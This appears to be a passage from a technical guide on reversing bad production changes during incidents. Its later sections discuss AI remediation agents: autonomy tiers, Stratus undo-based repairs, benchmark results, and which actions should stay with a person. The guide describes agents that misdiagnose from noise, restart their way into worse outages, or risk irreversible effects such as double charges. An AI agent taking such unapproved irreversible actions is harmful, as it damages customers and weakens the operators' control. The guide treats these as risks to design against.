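All these systems have trouble with actions that affect the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in the agent systems it covered, and that rollback of external effects such as payments was rarer still. Cordon can hold an email until its checks are complete, but once the email is sent, Cordon can only keep a record to help people deal with the consequences. For actions like these, Patil and colleagues fall back on restricting access, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

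Even read-only access can lead to permanent harm, for example if an agent includes customers' addresses in a public bug report.

Undoing a change also doesn't make up for the time a system was down. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the data too late to help them. The recovery probably also created more work, because the companies had spent the weekend using a three-month-old copy of the database, and someone then had to merge their new entries with the recovered data.

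## Reversing a bad change during an incident

When the checkout's original bug reaches every customer, 12,000 extra requests fail each minute, whether the team spends that minute noticing the fault, discussing it or typing a command. A fixed order of work saves time:

1. Stop every rollout, including agents' deployments and new data files.
2. List what changed shortly before the harm began.
3. Choose a reversal.
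4. Carry it out and write down the time.
5. Confirm that customers have recovered.
6. Only then look for the cause.

Stopping the rollouts keeps the fault from spreading. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, describes a team that moves traffic away from one copy of a service because a new release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors 30 minutes later when the next copy upgrades. The pause should also cover any job that deletes old servers, or the old version may disappear while the team decides whether to restore it.

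In step 2, the team only needs to identify a suspected cause. Mace, writing for Google and O'Reilly, recommends measures, such as rollback, that work without a full diagnosis, though engineers still need to know roughly what kind of failure they have.

Microsoft's incident records support this order. Satarin (2023), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, summarises a study by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues of 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended nearly 80% of all incidents without fixing code or configuration. Rollback was the most common remedy, used in 22.4% of incidents. Engineers used code fixes in 7.9%, and these took much longer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found a similar pattern in Microsoft's AI services, where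 engineers used rollback in 15.2% of incidents and code fixes in 7.6%.

Most of these incidents ended in some other way, often because no recent change had caused them. If the list in step 2 is empty, Mace suggests other measures, such as adding servers, moving traffic to another region, blocking a customer whose requests crash the service, or turning off resource-intensive functions.

Google's *Incident Response* advises agreeing on a chain of command and separate roles before an incident, and keeping a working record during it. In a checkout incident, one engineer could make the decisions, another could run the commands and a third could keep customers informed. Cloudflare now has a dedicated communications team that posts regular updates during major incidents, even when there is nothing new to report.

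### Choosing the reversal

| Reversal | Usual speed | What the team must have prepared | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a flag | About 30 seconds | A flag around the function, with a tested "off" setting | "Off" overloads the database, or the old path no longer works |
| Move traffic to the old version | Ten seconds if its servers are still running, about eight minutes if not | The old image, and data it can read | The old code misreads new data or, as at Knight Capital, mishandles current orders |
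| Restore settings | A minute or so, longer if servers must restart | Numbered copies of earlier files | The old settings don't suit the current code, or remove a protection |
| Restore data | Minutes to days | A tested backup and a log of later writes | It erases orders that customers placed after the backup |
| Fix forward | 15 minutes at the very least, often hours | A fast build, tests and a short staged rollout | The hurried fix contains a second fault |

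The team should normally use the fastest prepared reversal that covers the whole fault. Restoring data repairs existing damage but doesn't prevent more. If a bad version is deleting orders, the team has to turn it off before restoring them, or it will delete the restored orders too.

Fixing forward makes sense when no earlier version would work, for example after a change marked "no rollback". The team can still reduce the harm while it writes the fix, perhaps by turning off the affected function.

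### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose a new checkout function, behind a flag, checks every request against an outside address service that accepts 800 lookups a second. At 50% exposure, the checkout sends 500 lookups a second, and all of them succeed. At 14:00 the team raises the flag to 100%, the checkout sends 1,000 lookups a second, and 200 requests a second start to fail.

| Time | What happens | Extra failures since the previous row |
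|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The flag reaches 100% | – |
| 14:06 | An alarm goes off after five bad minutes and a minute's delay in the data | 72,000 |
| 14:10 | The engineer on call logs in and stops all rollouts | 48,000 |
| 14:19 | After searching three separate logs, she finds the flag change | 108,000 |
| 14:24 | The product manager who owns the flag agrees to turn it off | 60,000 |
| 14:26 | Every server has the new value | 24,000 |
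| 14:41 | Failures have stayed at 0.1% for 15 minutes, and the team starts looking for the cause | 0 |

Of the 312,000 extra failures, 72,000 (23%) come from slow detection, 216,000 (69%) from slow decision and 24,000 (8%) from slow reversal.

The decision is also the easiest part to shorten. If all changes to code, flags and data appeared in one log, the search might take one minute instead of nine. The checkout's rollout plan already lets anyone on the team roll back without permission, and extending that rule to flags would save another five minutes. These two measures would prevent 156,000 failures, half the total, and might take only a few days' work. Setting off the alarm after two bad minutes instead of five would prevent 36,000 failures but raise more false alarms. Making the reversal itself instant would prevent at most 24,000.

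The decision also took the longest in Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, but in Google's June 2025 outage, preparing and sending out the kill switch caused most of the delay. A team should therefore record all three durations in its own incidents before choosing what to improve.

Written instructions may help with the decision. In the Teams study, poor documentation, poor procedures and manual deployment steps delayed recovery in 30% of incidents even after engineers knew the cause. In Microsoft's AI services, incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner, though teams probably write guides mostly for familiar faults, which are easier to fix anyway.

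### When the reversal doesn't work

If a new file of fraud rules had gone out at 13:58, the engineer might have wrongly suspected it, restored the old file and seen no improvement. She can recognise this kind of mistake quickly by writing down a prediction before each reversal, such as "failures will fall below 0.2% within two minutes".

If three changes are equally likely to have caused the incident and each takes three minutes to reverse and check, trying them one at a time takes six minutes on average. Reversing all three together takes three minutes and saves 36,000 requests. This is safe only if the changes don't depend on each other. For example, a timeout setting and the code that reads it have to be reversed together.

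During its outage of 18 November 2025, Cloudflare spent more than an hour treating a symptom. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. Workers KV, a storage service, appeared to be slowing other services down, so engineers rerouted its traffic and limited some accounts. At 13:05 they reduced the harm by switching Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but failed less badly. They did not focus on restoring the file that was causing the errors until 13:37.

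A correct reversal can also fail because too many customers are waiting. Suppose the checkout can handle 1,500 requests a second and has been down long enough for 60,000 customers to be waiting, and their browsers each retry every ten seconds. When the servers return, they receive 6,000 retries a second on top of the normal 1,000 requests. They may spend all their time on requests that have already timed out in the browser, so the overload continues after the original fault is fixed.

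The team can limit traffic to 1,500 requests a second. That leaves room for 500 waiting customers a second, so the queue clears in two minutes. Browsers can also wait longer after each failed attempt, with a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. If the average wait grows to two minutes, 60,000 customers send only 500 retries a second, which the servers can handle.

Google faced the same problem in us-central1. It limited restarts and sent some of the traffic to multi-region databases, according to Cyber Security News. Cloudflare faced it after restoring the good file on 18 November. A backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard from 14:40 until 15:30, by which time engineers had added enough capacity.

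### When the repair tools are broken too

A team can know which change to reverse and still be unable to access the tools to reverse it. Cloudflare's staff log in to their internal systems through the company's own security products, so an outage of the whole network can lock them out of the tools they need to repair it. Cloudflare had emergency routes, but only a handful of people could use them, and the routes gave access to few tools.

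As part of the "Code Orange" repairs described earlier, Cloudflare listed the tools that engineers need to see, debug and change production. It then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering organisation. Cloudflare hasn't published how long they took to regain access.

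Status pages can have the same weakness. In June 2025, Google posted its first public report about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also affected its status page, according to the company's explanation quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025).

The checkout team should list everything it uses between the alarm and the reversal, including the chat system and the service that sends login codes. Each one needs a substitute that doesn't run on the checkout's servers or network. Emergency credentials should expire after a few hours, and any use of them should alert the whole team, because an attacker could use them too.

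An emergency route should bypass the broken login system but keep the safety checks. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against manual emergency procedures that leave out steps, and recommends automating the most difficult procedures because they are difficult. The emergency route could therefore start the same rollback program the team uses every week.

### An agent that proposes the rollback

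An AI agent can search logs before the on-call engineer is online. In what Vercel calls a typical case from its own production systems, a bad deployment goes out at 11 p.m. and a checkout page starts to return errors. By the time the engineer logs in, Vercel Agent has traced the errors to a deployment made four minutes earlier and recommended a rollback. The engineer approves, and the agent restores the previous version, then starts writing a fix. Recovery takes less than three minutes from the alert.

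In the checkout incident, deciding in two minutes instead of 18 would have prevented 192,000 failures. However, Vercel's example is an easy one because there was only one recent change to suspect and an old version was ready to restore. The company doesn't say how often the agent blames the wrong deployment.

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose giving an agent more freedom as it proves itself:

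| Tier | What the agent may do | What it needs to reach the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Recommend | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| T1 | Act after a person approves | 90% agreement with the approvers over 50 actions |
| T2 | Act within limits, such as rolling back a canary with at most 20% of traffic | 95% success over 100 deployments, with no policy violations |
| T3 | Act freely, with a kill switch and continuous audit | – |

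The idea is sensible, but the tests are too short. An agent that is right only 75% of the time has about a one in ten chance of passing the first test. An agent that completes 100 deployments without a violation could still have a violation rate of 3%. The policy also lets the agent roll back a canary when it reports more than 80% confidence, but a model's reported confidence is a weaker basis for that decision than the statistical tests described earlier.

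Baqar and colleagues tried the first three tiers on a web dashboard over eight weeks, but they describe the results as "anonymized/simulated". Their table shows average recovery time falling from 65 minutes to 48, while their text has it falling from 72 to 41. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much time such an agent saves.

### Stratus: repairs that the system can undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let agents repair a system without approval as long as the system can undo what they do. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo bad repairs. Stratus measures how bad the situation is with a score:

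*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

The weights *w* are positive numbers. Stratus records the state of the system, and the repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity has not risen, Stratus keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent undoes the commands in reverse order, and the repair agent tries a different repair. In one example, installing a faulty image raises severity from 15 to 30, and Stratus returns it to 15.

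This works only if one agent at a time can change the system and every undo is exact. Stratus rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The Stratus paper acknowledges that perfect undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for effects outside the system. A repair that charged customers twice might not change the score.

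The guarantee also covers only the severity before and after each repair, not during it. In another example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9. Stratus counts this as a steady improvement, but customers would have experienced the increase to 18.

Using GPT-4o, Stratus repaired nine of 13 simulated failures (69.2%) in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 46.2% for the best competing agent. It repaired only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without undoing its failed repairs. The sample is small, but the difference between nine and three suggests that failed repairs left in place make later ones much harder.

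Stratus also repaired nine of 18 failures in a second benchmark, ITBench. This result is less impressive because eight of the failures disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a bad setting.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 90 failures, with three attempts at each. Thirteen of the failures were of kinds that the earlier benchmarks didn't include, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. Some runs also included "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the failure.

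| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, with noise | Repaired and correctly diagnosed, no noise | New kinds repaired, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 76.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 28.2% |

More recent models probably do better, but all the agents tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even if it was noise, and an agent might do harm that way. In the runs without noise, Stratus still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, which fits Mace's point that a team can end an outage before understanding it.

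The results for self-sustaining overloads are more worrying. No agent identified both interacting causes, and restarts made up 29–40% of the commands Claude Code and Codex used to change the system. At a checkout with 60,000 customers waiting, another restart could prolong the outage.

The agents weren't especially fast either, and an engineer with a good change log and a flag to turn off could match their speed. Average repair times without noise ranged from about six minutes for Codex to 13 for Stratus, counting attempts that ran out of time as 30 minutes.

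### One responder at a time

Two responders can undo each other's work. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent trying to delete a server permanently while another tries to delete and recreate it. If the agent recreating the server acts first, the other agent's deletion fails, and its retry destroys the replacement. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent learns what the other was trying to do.

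Stratus's lock prevents this among its own agents, but it doesn't stop an engineer or another company's agent from making changes. The checkout could have one lock for each incident. Only the person or agent holding it would be allowed to change production, and an engineer could always take it from an agent.

### What can be automatic

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes dividing repairs by risk. Low-risk repairs have a well-tested rollback, while high-risk ones include database migrations, broad policy changes and permanent edits to settings. The software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, controls what the agent may do.

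A rough calculation for the checkout gives the same division. At ten orders a second, the 20% fault loses 600 orders if waiting for a person takes five minutes. If a mistaken rollback could cause an hour of equally bad failures, or 7,200 lost orders, rolling back immediately is better as long as the chance of that is below about 8%. Restoring the 02:00 backup from the earlier example would erase 450,000 orders, which lowers the limit to about 0.13%. A well-tested rollback can meet the first limit, but few teams could show that an automatic restore meets the second.

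| Action | Who may start it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all rollouts | Software or an agent | None, since a needless pause costs only time |
| Roll back a canary | Software | The canary breaks a limit set in advance |
| Turn off a flag | Software or an agent | The team has tested "off" with this version, and the function isn't a protection such as the fraud check |
| Return all traffic to the old version, or restore earlier settings | An agent during the bake time, a person afterwards | The old version can read current data, and nobody has marked the change "no rollback" |
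| Restore data, send refunds or fix forward | A person | An agent may prepare the plan and a preview |

Ordinary software can handle the first two rows. An agent is most useful for finding the suspect change, which took the engineer nine minutes. The agent's permissions should cover only the actions in the rows assigned to it.

Refunds need a person partly because an agent may not know whether an action worked. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 such faults, includes one where a payment service takes the money but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it tries again without checking, the customer may pay twice.

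The agent also needs the option of doing nothing. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the hard part is deciding whether to act, and lets the agent gather more evidence, call a person or leave the system alone. An agent that must always choose a repair will eventually roll back a good version when the problem is an outside failure, such as an outage at a bank.

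*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that tries each repair in a copy of production and allows it in production only if a rollback seems likely enough to work. Some dangers, such as exceeding the address service's limit of 800 lookups, might not appear in a copy without full traffic.

### Rehearsing both kinds

The team can test automatic reversals on an ordinary working day. Once a month, it could release a deliberately faulty version to staff and time how long the software takes to withdraw that version. The test has to follow the same path as a real release. Google learned this from an outage of Google Calendar. It had tested the change extensively, but the tests didn't follow the path of real use, so they didn't show how the change would behave.

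To test an agent, the team can replay past incidents in a copy of the checkout and add unrelated disturbances, as SREGym does. Some of the tests should have no bad change to find, so that the right answer is to call an engineer. Others should include an overload that a restart would make worse.

People need to practice the reversals they will have to choose themselves. Mace warns that measures nobody uses will fail when the team needs them, and adds that regular use reveals their side effects. Every three months, an engineer who didn't write the instructions could return the checkout to its previous version, restore a backup into a separate database and reach the flag service with the normal login switched off. A colleague should time detection, decision and reversal separately.

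In some drills, the agent should propose the wrong rollback to test whether the team's engineers check a proposal before approving it. This matters because most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. In other drills, the agent should be unavailable, since the outage that breaks the checkout may also break the agent.
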